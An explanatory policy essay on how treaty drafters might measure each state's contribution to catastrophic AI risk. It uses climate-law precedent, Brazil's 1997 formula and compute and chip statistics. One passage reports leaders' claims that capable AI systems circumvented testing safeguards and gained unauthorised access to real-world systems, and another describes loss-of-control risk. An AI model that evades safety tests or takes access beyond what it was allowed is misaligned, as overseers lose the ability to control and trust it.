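# Measuring a state's contribution to global AI risk for assigning treaty duties

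## What a measure of national contribution would be for

A contribution measure scores or ranks each state by how much it adds to a shared danger. Climate diplomats use greenhouse gas emissions, which they can total for each country over a year or a century. Governments have no agreed equivalent for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They would need one for a treaty that put heavier duties on the states that add more to the risk of a global catastrophe, meaning deaths on a vast scale or a permanent loss of human control over events. Those duties might include opening laboratories to inspectors, paying for a common institution or accepting limits on what developers may build.

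Such a treaty needs a reason why one state owes more than another, and a number to set how much more. The best-known reason is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share a duty to act on a common problem, but to different degrees. The principle has two grounds, which people often conflate. One is contribution: a state that did more to cause a problem should do more to fix it. The other is capacity: a state with more money, skill and technology should do more because it can. The International Court of Justice included both in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, holding that a fair division of burdens takes account of "States' historical and current contributions to cumulative GHG emissions" and of their present capabilities and circumstances (quoted in Badanova 2025).

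Capacity and contribution can pick out different states. A wealthy country with good universities, a competent civil service and no AI developer has plenty of capacity but contributes little to AI risk. A small country that rents land and sells cheap power to a foreign developer may contribute a lot despite having little capacity. If a treaty assigned duties by capacity alone, its drafters could use national income and would need no theory of AI risk. They would need a measure of contribution only if duties depended at least partly on contribution.

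Climate law also shows that a reason for assigning duties settles little when states disagree about the rule for applying it. The 1992 climate convention sorted states by name into annexes. The 2015 Paris Agreement refers to "developed" and "developing" countries but gives little detail on which countries belong in each group. Before the Court, Argentina argued that the old lists still apply, while South Africa argued that the classes are dynamic and that more countries may come to identify as developed. The judges agreed that a state's status is "not static" but, as Badanova points out, did not explain how a state moves from one class to the other.

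### From national activity to catastrophic harm

An AI treaty of this kind would mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models are trained on specialised chips that a few companies design and manufacture. A state that supplies the chips, or the equipment for making them, is an enabling state. A developer or cloud company installs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in a data centre, and the state where the data centre is located is the host state. The developer carries out a training run there, which can last for months. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts the data well. Further training on graded tasks makes it better at following instructions, writing code and working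 on a computer unattended.

Compute means processing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train one model.

The developer then decides how other people reach the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which lets it refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer's home state is the one where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or where its controlling owners are based. One model can easily involve half a dozen states. For example, a Californian company might train it in a Gulf data centre, on chips from a Taiwanese factory that uses Dutch machines, and release it to users everywhere.

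One route to catastrophe is misuse, where a person or group uses a model to design a pathogen, for example, or to attack power grids and hospitals. Another is loss of control, where a model pursues aims that its developer never intended and people cannot stop it. Signatories of the November 2026 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) undertake to build common methods of evaluation, with a particular focus on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and on growing autonomy and loss of control. The concern has some basis in events. Leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, wrote in September that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

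A race between developers or between states harms nobody by itself, but it reduces the caution that limits the other dangers. A company that expects a rival to release first may cut its testing short, and a government that fears a rival power will get ahead may prefer not to intervene. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September that it was too late to call for a halt, given "the superpower rivalry and the huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Races are hard for any contribution measure to capture because a state can raise the total risk by provoking haste abroad, which a count of its own chips or models will miss entirely.

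So there is a chain. National activity (chips, training runs, releases) produces capability, which is what the models can do. Capability becomes a hazard once it lies within reach of someone who would abuse it, or belongs to a system that might act against its operators. And a hazard has some probability of ending in harm, which depends on safeguards, on defences in the rest of the world and on luck. In rough notation:

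P(harm) = P(dangerous capability) × P(harmful attempt, given the capability) × P(defences fail, given the attempt)

A measure that counted only training compute could give the same score to two states that add very different amounts of risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer in state A and a developer in state B each spend the same compute on one model, and that each model has a 50% chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. State A's developer sells guarded access, and the chance of a harmful attempt, whether by a person or by the model itself, is 1%. State B's developer publishes the parameters, and the chance is 10%. Defences fail half the time in both cases. State A then adds a risk of 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one chance in 400, while state B adds one chance in 40.

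Measuring catastrophic harm directly would be better, but nobody can, because AI has caused no global catastrophe and there is no frequency to observe. Near misses are a poor substitute. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites figures from an OECD monitor in which documented AI incidents rise from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% of these incidents concern robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Such a count mostly reflects everyday failures, and partly how closely journalists are looking, so a state could have the most incidents and still add almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophe.

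Every candidate measure is a proxy for a state's contribution to risk. Training compute, chip stocks, chip exports and the hosting of foreign developers all come at the start of the causal chain that leads to risk. A count of frontier models measures capability, which comes later in the chain. A count of open-weight releases goes slightly further, because release affects who can use that capability. Anyone who uses one of these measures has to argue that it correlates with risk.

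### Five tests for a contribution measure

What would make one proxy better than another? Five tests cover most of what a treaty drafter would care about.

1. It tracks risk. When a state's score goes up, the danger it adds should usually go up as well. States A and B above show how compute can fail here, and there is a second problem, which is time: developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed amount of compute buys more danger each year.

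2. Drafters can attribute it to a state. Companies train models, and states sign treaties. Some rule has to connect them, and the home state, the host state and the enabling states are all plausible answers for the same model. The data must also exist at national level. When Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, looked at the energy use of data centres, many of the available studies grouped countries into regions too broad to be of much use.

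3. Outsiders can observe it. A treaty body should be able to check a score without taking the state's word for it. Large data centres are hard to hide. What a developer trains inside one, and how capable an unreleased model is, are much harder to see.

4. It resists gaming. States and companies will look for ways to lower the score without lowering the risk. One way is leakage, the movement of a counted activity to a place or form that the measure does not count. Ray saw the same danger in emissions rules for data centres, where uneven standards could create "carbon havens" in developing countries with lax regulation.

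5. It is acceptable to those it binds. No state has to join a treaty, and the states with the highest scores have the most to lose by joining. They are also the ones whose absence would matter most. Nor will they treat the choice of quantity as a technical detail. In the climate talks, as Ray describes them, the parties pushed for whichever metrics suited their own account of who was to blame.

These tests conflict. The quantities that outsiders can observe most easily are at the start of the chain, where the connection to harm is weakest. Evaluations of what a model can do are more closely connected to harm, but they require access that developers and governments may refuse. How far a measure can acceptably fall short of these tests depends on what it is used for. A crude measure might be good enough for dividing the budget of an international institution, where a mistake costs a state some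 money, but it would be much harder to defend as the basis for a cap on training runs.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh unintentionally raise a doubt about the whole exercise. They warn of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a systemic risk for all, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. If AI risk works this way, the state that matters most is the one with the weakest safeguards, which may not be the one with the most chips. A measure based on volume of activity would then identify the wrong country. The barrel is probably too simple a picture, since a country with no capable models and no access to any adds little risk, however weak its safeguards. But fewer countries fit that description now that open-weight models are in circulation.

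### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Several governments moved towards international rules for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, but so far nothing binding has resulted. Norway and Finland led the Call for Control, published on 21 September and signed by leaders or ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Garekar describes the Call as a demand for binding oversight, but on institutions it only asks UN members to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Because such a threshold applies to a model, it would determine when governments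 meet but not which duties each of them has.

Five days after the Call, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The climate convention works this way and includes CBDR among its principles. A contribution measure would therefore fit naturally into the kind of convention Singapore raised. Balakrishnan also insisted that any lasting arrangement give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models.

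The Paris text followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government gave it a different title. Of the texts governments signed that autumn, it comes closest to dividing up responsibility. Its signatories hold that everyone involved in AI is responsible and accountable, "based on their role in this ecosystem", but the roles are those of policy makers, researchers and developers. Developers undertake to disclose known risks and build in ways of shutting their models down, and they acknowledge the danger of users removing a model's safeguards. Policy makers recognise a need for legal clarity about who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The declaration does not distinguish one state's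 duties from another's, so Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, both signatories, take on the same commitments.

The published lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for signature. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The wording also varies slightly. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification", but the Canadian version omits "verification". Verification is important for a contribution measure because a score that nobody can verify fails the third test.

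Neither the United States nor China is on the launch list of the Call or on any of these Paris lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting but his government did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so three American companies accepted commitments that their government had not. Google and Meta did not sign, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The United States did join nine other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration concerns who gets sensitive AI technology rather than what the states that already have it owe to others.

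Agreement at the UN looks no easier. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, 2026, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). The draft would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. A formula that ranked states by the danger they pose would meet much more resistance.

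The clearest proposal for unequal duties comes from experts rather than governments. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a group for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and universities in China, Britain, Germany and Brazil. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would assign obligations by each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation, citing the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a precedent. They object that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the rules.

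All of these criteria belong to the capacity ground. Technological capacity may overlap with contribution, because the states best able to govern frontier models are often the ones whose companies build them. But two equally capable states would get equal duties even if one had careless developers and the other careful ones. The governance foundation criterion could even give lighter duties to states that add more risk, because weak institutions would reduce a state's duties but, under the barrel effect, increase global risk. Fairness may be a good reason to give such a state lighter duties, but not to think that it adds less risk.

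Four years earlier, Ray, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, had urged developing countries to explore applying CBDR to the climate impact of AI, such as the emissions from training large models and running data centres. Existing accounts already measure that harm in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody can convert those tonnes into a probability of losing control of a model.

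None of these proposals assigns duties by a measured contribution to AI risk. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh come closest, remarking that technologically leading developers should bear responsibility for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models. This would give one group heavier duties, but they offer no measure for deciding which developers belong to it or how much each developer's home state would owe.

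## How climate negotiators measured each country's contribution

In 1997, Brazil proposed a way to measure each country's contribution to climate change. The science behind it improved a great deal over the next three decades, but governments never agreed to use it to set countries' duties.

### Why a running total of carbon dioxide works

Regulators of ordinary pollution look at current emissions because smoke over a city clears quickly, but carbon dioxide accumulates. *The importance of historical responsibility in the context of the international regime* (Miguez and de Oliveira, 2011) reports that around 20% of the carbon dioxide humans emit stays in the atmosphere for more than 800 years, and about 10% for roughly 200,000 years. Greenhouse gases also mix completely in the atmosphere within about two weeks, so an air sample can't show which country the carbon came from. But because a tonne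 has much the same effect wherever it was released, an accountant can work out each country's emissions from fuel records.

Warming is also nearly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that humans have ever emitted, a relation that *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) recommends as a robust tool for projecting climate. A simplified form of the equation in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) is:

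warming ≈ k × (sum of all past CO₂ emissions)

Climate scientists call the constant k the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) equates 0.023°C of warming with about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which puts k at roughly 0.46°C per trillion tonnes. A country that has emitted 100 billion tonnes has therefore caused a little under 0.05°C of warming. Total human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026).

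A treaty that divides up a burden needs only each country's share of the warming, and in a share the constant cancels out:

country's share = country's cumulative CO₂ ÷ world's cumulative CO₂

Two governments could disagree about k by a factor of two and still agree on every country's share.

### Brazil's 1997 formula

This shortcut did not exist in 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, so Brazil's delegation had to use a climate model. The protocol would set emission targets for the industrialised states listed in Annex I of the climate convention (UNFCCC). The convention's secretariat later summarised Brazil's plan in *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* (2001).

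Brazil proposed that the industrialised states together cut their emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020. An agreed simple climate model would estimate how much each state's emissions over a chosen period had raised the planet's average surface temperature. Each state would take on a share of the joint cut equal to its share of the group's responsibility for that warming. A state that missed its target would pay a penalty for each excess tonne of carbon, and the money would go into a clean development fund for projects in developing countries.

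Suppose, using invented figures, that the group emitted 1,000 units in 1990 and has to cut 300. A country that industrialised early emits only 100 units but has caused 20% of the group's warming, so it must make 20% of the cut. That is 60 units, or 60% of its emissions. A country that industrialised late emits 200 units and has caused 10% of the warming, so it must cut 30 units, or 15% of its emissions. If every state had to cut by the same percentage, both would cut 30%.

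The formula determined how much each industrialised state owed, but Annex I had already determined which states owed anything. Brazil also had an obvious interest in using temperature as the measure. Miguez and de Oliveira, who both worked for Brazilian ministries, point out that developing countries produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 1990 but accounted for only 12% of the temperature increase up to that year. The reason is what they call double accumulation. Emissions build up into a concentration of gas, and the heat that the gas traps builds up over the years into a higher temperature, so older emissions have had longer to raise the temperature.

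In the first version of the model, temperature rose in proportion to the total heat trapped over time, as if the planet lost none of it to space. According to the secretariat's note, this proportionality holds only for very short periods, and Brazil later corrected the model.

### From Kyoto to Warsaw

The negotiators at Kyoto did not adopt the formula. They gave each industrialised state its own percentage target for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Miguez and de Oliveira complain that these targets were not based on any objective criterion. The clean development mechanism replaced the proposed penalty fund, and the rest of the proposal went to the convention's scientific advisory body.

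Governments showed little interest at first. The secretariat asked them to nominate more experts and received only a few names. The advisory body had also invited them to submit relevant information, but none did. Fourteen experts met in Bonn in May 2001 and avoided policy questions. Two years later, Britain, Brazil and Germany initiated a larger effort, the Ad Hoc Group on Modelling and Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change (MATCH), which involved more than 40 researchers from 14 countries.

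The group's final report, in the UNFCCC's *Results of the work on scientific and methodological aspects* (2008), concluded that researchers could now estimate each country's contribution "with some scientific confidence" for the gases covered by the Kyoto Protocol, except for emissions from forestry and land-use change. But the report also acknowledged that governments had dropped the original purpose of setting targets.

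The group's most detailed paper came two years later. In *Contributions of individual countries' emissions to climate change and their uncertainty*, Höhne, Blum and colleagues (2010) compiled emissions for 192 countries from 1750 onwards and gave the same data to five modelling teams. The choice of model affected each country's estimated share considerably less than uncertainty in the old emissions data did. Climate modelling, which had looked like the hard part in 1997, was therefore no longer the main difficulty. Höhne and colleagues specified that they had measured causal "contribution", and that moral responsibility is a separate judgement.

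Brazil tried again at the 2013 climate conference in Warsaw, asking for much less. The Government of Brazil's *Development of a reference methodology on historical responsibilities by the IPCC* (2013) proposed that the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) design a simplified method for calculating each country's contribution from its emissions since 1850. Each government would still choose its own target, rather than have a formula set one from the result, and the figures would serve as a reference for that government and everyone else.

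The United States and the European Union blocked Brazil's proposal, although 130 nations supported it (Morales, 2013, *U.S., EU, Reject Brazilian Call for Climate Equity Metric*). Australia and Canada also opposed discussing it. "They flatly reject that possibility of at least discussing it," Brazil's lead envoy said. They probably resisted even a nonbinding figure because, once officially published, it would come up in every later argument about money and liability.

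Brazil's environment ministry then commissioned its own calculation. Rocha, Krapp and colleagues published it in *Historical responsibility for climate change* (2015), in the month the Paris conference opened. The Paris Agreement contains no such calculation. Each state decides what it will do and explains why it thinks that is fair. Rajamani calls this self-differentiation in *Untangling the Gordian knot* (2026).

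### How far the shares move

A country's share depends on choices that can't be settled by measurement, and some of these choices change it substantially. The governments that objected at Warsaw could have pointed to this weakness. The figures below come from the MATCH report, except the last row, which comes from Höhne and colleagues.

| Choice | Change | Effect on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Start year | 1990 instead of 1890 | OECD countries lose 6 percentage points, Asia gains 8 |
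| Gases and sources | Fossil CO₂ only, instead of all Kyoto gases and land use | OECD countries gain 21 points, Asia loses 14 |
| Land-use data | One published dataset instead of another | Latin America falls from 14% to 8% |
| Ozone-forming gases | Included instead of left out | Middle East rises from 2.0% to 2.4% |
| Indicator | Cumulative emissions instead of warming in 2100 | India's share is 1.4 times as large |

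Diplomats argue most about which year to start counting from. The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) cites an IPCC finding that about 58% of all human greenhouse gas emissions up to 2019 dated from before 1990. A count that begins in 1990 leaves out more than half of those emissions. Some governments defend that year by arguing that nobody can be blamed for harm they did not know about, which is a moral argument rather than a causal one. Höhne and colleagues found that, for the larger emitters, the start year changes a country's share by a factor of about 1.3 on average and 2.2 at most. Within the G8, it matters most for Britain, France and Germany, which have burned coal on a large scale for the longest time.

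The choice of which emissions to count can matter far more. For a third of the larger emitters, shares change by a factor of 5 to 90 depending on whether the total includes land use and gases other than carbon dioxide. These emitters are mostly poorer countries with little industry and a lot of farming or deforestation. Brazil's share changes by a factor of five. The 1997 proposal's illustrative figures counted only carbon dioxide from energy and cement, and on that basis Brazil had caused 0.32% of the warming up to 1990.

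The choice of which gases and sources to count also changes the shares assigned to rich and poor countries as groups. Miguez and de Oliveira quote figures, based only on carbon dioxide from energy, that attribute about 26% of the warming from emissions between 1850 and 2005 to countries outside Annex I. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, counted all greenhouse gases up to 2010 and put developing countries' share of cumulative emissions at 48%. The two figures measure slightly different things over slightly different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from methane and cleared forests. People can therefore cite credible figures to argue either that rich countries caused climate change or that responsibility is now about even.

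The choice of indicator changes a few countries' shares by up to a factor of two, but for most the difference is around 10%. Cumulative emissions give a tonne from 1900 the same weight as a tonne from 2000. Warming to date gives less weight to the latest emissions, because the oceans heat up slowly and those emissions have not yet had their full effect. Russia therefore has a larger share of warming to date than of cumulative emissions, since it emitted a great deal in the 1980s and much less afterwards. Warming in 2100 gives little weight to methane from past decades, because methane lasts only about 12 years in the air, and this lowers the shares of India and Bangladesh.

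Overall, MATCH concluded that choices of policy generally had a larger influence on the results than choices of science.

All the group's figures assign emissions to the territory where they occurred. The main alternative, consumption accounting, assigns them to the country whose residents buy the product. If a Chinese steelworks emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a girder for a bridge in Britain, territorial accounting counts them toward China's total and consumption accounting counts them toward Britain's. The world total stays the same, but exporters of manufactured goods get smaller shares and importers get larger ones. Emissions could even be assigned to the country that sold the coal. Consumption accounting appeals to people who suspect that rich countries have cut their emissions by importing goods they used to make. But it needs detailed data on trade and supply chains, which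 are hard to find for 1950 and mostly unavailable for 1850.

Some emissions are hard to assign by territory. Ships and aircraft emit over the high seas, so Wheatley puts them in a separate group. Together they have cooled the planet very slightly, because sulphur from ships' fuel reflects sunlight. Borders also change over time, and Höhne and colleagues applied today's borders to past emissions.

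### When contributions do not add up

Carbon dioxide is unusually convenient because the effects of different countries' emissions nearly add up. Methane's effects do not, because an extra tonne traps less heat when there is more methane in the air. Its heating effect rises roughly with the square root of its concentration, so the effect of one country's methane depends on how much everyone else has emitted.

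If two countries emit 64 and 36 units of such a gas, and the warming is the square root of their total emissions, together they cause √100 = 10 units of warming. How much of that warming did each country cause?

The leave-one-out contribution is the amount by which warming would fall if one country's emissions had never happened and all else stayed the same. Without the larger emitter, warming would fall from 10 to √36 = 6, a contribution of 4. Without the smaller one, it would fall to √64 = 8, a contribution of 2. These contributions sum to 6, which leaves 4 units of warming unassigned. Another method measures the warming each country would cause if it emitted alone. This gives 8 and 6, which sum to 14, more than the total warming. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the warming a country adds over every order in which the countries could be added. The larger emitter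 adds 8 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 6. The smaller one adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 4.

| Method | Larger emitter | Smaller emitter | Sum | Larger emitter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to emissions | 6.4 | 3.6 | 10 | 64% |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| Each country alone | 8 | 6 | 14 | 57% |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |

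All four rows rest on the same physics and the same perfect data. Better instruments would not help anyone choose between them.

Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven such methods on realistic examples of the Brazilian approach. They thought the best suited were the marginal method, which looks at the effect of a small change in each country's emissions, and a time-sliced method. The choice of method typically changed the results by a few per cent at most, about a fifth of the spread that came from other choices, such as which model to use and which gases to include. The differences between methods were largest for regions whose emissions had followed an unusual path over time.

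The problem is larger for countries whose emissions include a lot of methane. Wheatley compared leave-one-out contributions with Shapley values for the years 1850 to 2022. The leave-one-out figures for all countries added up to about 3% less than the actual warming. The missing warming is 0.023°C, which he equates with 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. The shortfall was about 14% for New Zealand and Uruguay. Researchers can scale up every country's figure to match the actual total, as the MATCH modellers did with their marginal figures, but a uniform correction still undercounts the countries with the most methane.

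Wheatley concludes that physical science alone can't settle how to divide warming among countries, and that the best achievable method is one that reasonable parties would accept. He prefers Shapley values because they assign all of the warming and count none of it twice. Calculating them exactly requires a model run for every possible combination of countries, which is infeasible for 200 countries, so he worked mostly with negotiating blocs.

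Experts at Bonn in 2001 saw a worse problem in the step from temperature to damage, which is what people care about. They noted that damage probably rises faster than temperature, and that a small amount of extra warming could cause a catastrophic change in the climate. In that case it becomes very difficult to say which emitter caused what. Climate researchers could mostly avoid this problem by measuring only contributions to temperature.

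### What the International Court of Justice settled

The Court's 2025 opinion said that a fair division of burdens takes account of past as well as present emissions. This was a bigger step than it may appear. Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, points out that neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement mentions historical responsibility. The phrase appears only once in governments' decisions under the climate treaties, in the preamble to a 2010 text from Cancún that the Mexican hosts presented in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. On her reading, the Court has now decisively resolved the dispute over contribution by establishing that it is a ground for treating states differently.

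Some states also argued that it is hard to hold any one state responsible when so many have contributed over so long a period. The Court disagreed, finding it "scientifically possible to determine each State's total contribution to global emissions", past and present. An injured state may pursue one contributor without pursuing them all, and the Court cited its own ruling in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, where it had accepted that each of those who cause an injury can be partly responsible for it.

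But under the opinion, a state's share of emissions does not determine its share of legal responsibility. Emitting is not in itself unlawful. A state acts unlawfully when it breaches a duty, for instance by failing to take reasonable steps to regulate the companies on its territory. A small emitter that was negligent may therefore owe compensation even though a large emitter that met its duties may owe none. A claimant must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own losses. The Court left responsibility to be apportioned case by case.

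When the Court explained how much care international law demands of a state, it relied on the state's capabilities and did not say whether a large contribution raises the standard. Rajamani calls this omission telling. The Court also held that states must cooperate to reach concrete emission targets or a methodology for deciding what each state should contribute to the effort. Rajamani finds this both surprisingly prescriptive and vague, since states have discussed such methodologies for three decades and agreed on very little.

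The Court did not supply a method either. Matthias Petel observes in *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court says developed countries must do more but does not make clear how much more. The Court did not choose between equal emission allowances for every person and allowances that partly follow past emissions, although the two would give rich countries very different budgets. Under the Paris Agreement, each government still assesses the fairness of its own plan, and the five-yearly review covers only collective progress.

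### What made carbon measurable, and what stayed in dispute

Carbon dioxide was well suited to measuring countries' contributions. A tonne does about the same harm whoever emits it and however carefully they do so. Tonnes can also be added together, so one country's score barely depends on what the others do. The historical records are long, and Höhne and colleagues put the uncertainty in carbon dioxide from energy and industry at about 5% for recent national reports and only 15% for the dataset that goes back to 1750. Most of the people who kept the underlying coal and cement records did not know that a climate treaty might use them, so they had no reason to distort the numbers. Researchers could also check their models against a temperature record.

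AI activity has few of these advantages. Equal amounts of compute can carry unequal risks, as with the invented states A and B, and researchers have no equivalent of the temperature record. The harms people fear from AI are also closer to the damage the Bonn experts found so hard to attribute, where a small addition tips the system into disaster, than to a steady rise in temperature.

Good data did not end the climate disputes. Governments still disagree about when to start counting, which gases and sources to include, whether to attribute emissions to the producer or the buyer of goods, and whether past emissions should affect present duties at all. In 1997 a critic of Brazil's plan could fairly call its model crude. By 2013 researchers had spent a decade fixing that, but the United States and the European Union would not put the subject on the agenda.

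## Counting training runs and chips by country

Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to tonnes of carbon dioxide. It is a physical quantity that can be added up across countries, and researchers already publish national figures. Drafters could count the training compute used over a year, which is a flow like annual emissions, or the chips that a country hosts or its companies own on a given date, which are a stock. The stock is more like a country's power stations than its past emissions, because it shows what developers could do rather than what they have done. A state can host many chips that never train a frontier model.

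### The size of one training run

To estimate a training run, researchers usually start from a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

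A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. If developers achieve 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about 104 days. An inspector could also estimate a run's compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were, without asking the developer for N or D. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the largest known run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 14 times as much as the example.

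The formula covers only the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts each graded task many times, using compute that D does not include. It also leaves out failed runs and the small experiments that help developers choose a design.

A count of training runs leaves out inference, the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, answering queries can use more energy within months than training did if a model is widely used. A risk measure should probably account for inference, because developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one, and a country with more chips can run more copies of a model at once.

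N counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only some of theirs. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, an official who entered the larger number would overstate its compute by a factor of 15.

The official will often have neither number. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch then estimates the compute from the hardware or, if it knows too little about the hardware, from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't show that compute predicts capability, because Epoch derived the compute from the capability.

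The public record of training runs also lags. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year after its release in July 2025, even though it estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have almost certainly carried out much larger runs since Grok 4, but nobody outside has estimated their size.

### How many chips, where, and whose

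Chips are easier to count than training runs, because companies sell them and report the revenue. Stanford HAI puts the world's compute stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which divides each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

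Epoch AI's own total for the same date, published in May 2026 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, is higher, at about 20 million. Stanford's figure was probably incomplete, since it implies that the stock grew by only half a million in the last quarter of 2025, after growing by almost four million in the quarter before. Both figures count chips sold. Data centres take weeks or months to install them, so Epoch thinks between 12 and 16 million were running at the end of the year.

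All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI infers sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two. It leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, because running an agent also depends on memory and on communication between chips. A country that bought mostly new chips could therefore increase its share of the world total more under one unit than under the other.

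For national shares, Epoch has three sets of figures, each with its own rule for deciding which country gets the credit.

| What Epoch counts | Date | United States | China | Which country gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | The one where the cluster stands |
| Chips sold since 2022, by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% | The owner's home state |
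| Chips sold since 2022, by destination | Published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | The one where the chips ended up |

A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together. The Epoch AI cluster data rely on what researchers can find out about individual sites and cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the country shares, notes that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many customers rent computing remotely.

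The ownership figures cover far more of the world's chips. The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's compute. The Chinese share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and excludes chips smuggled into China and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

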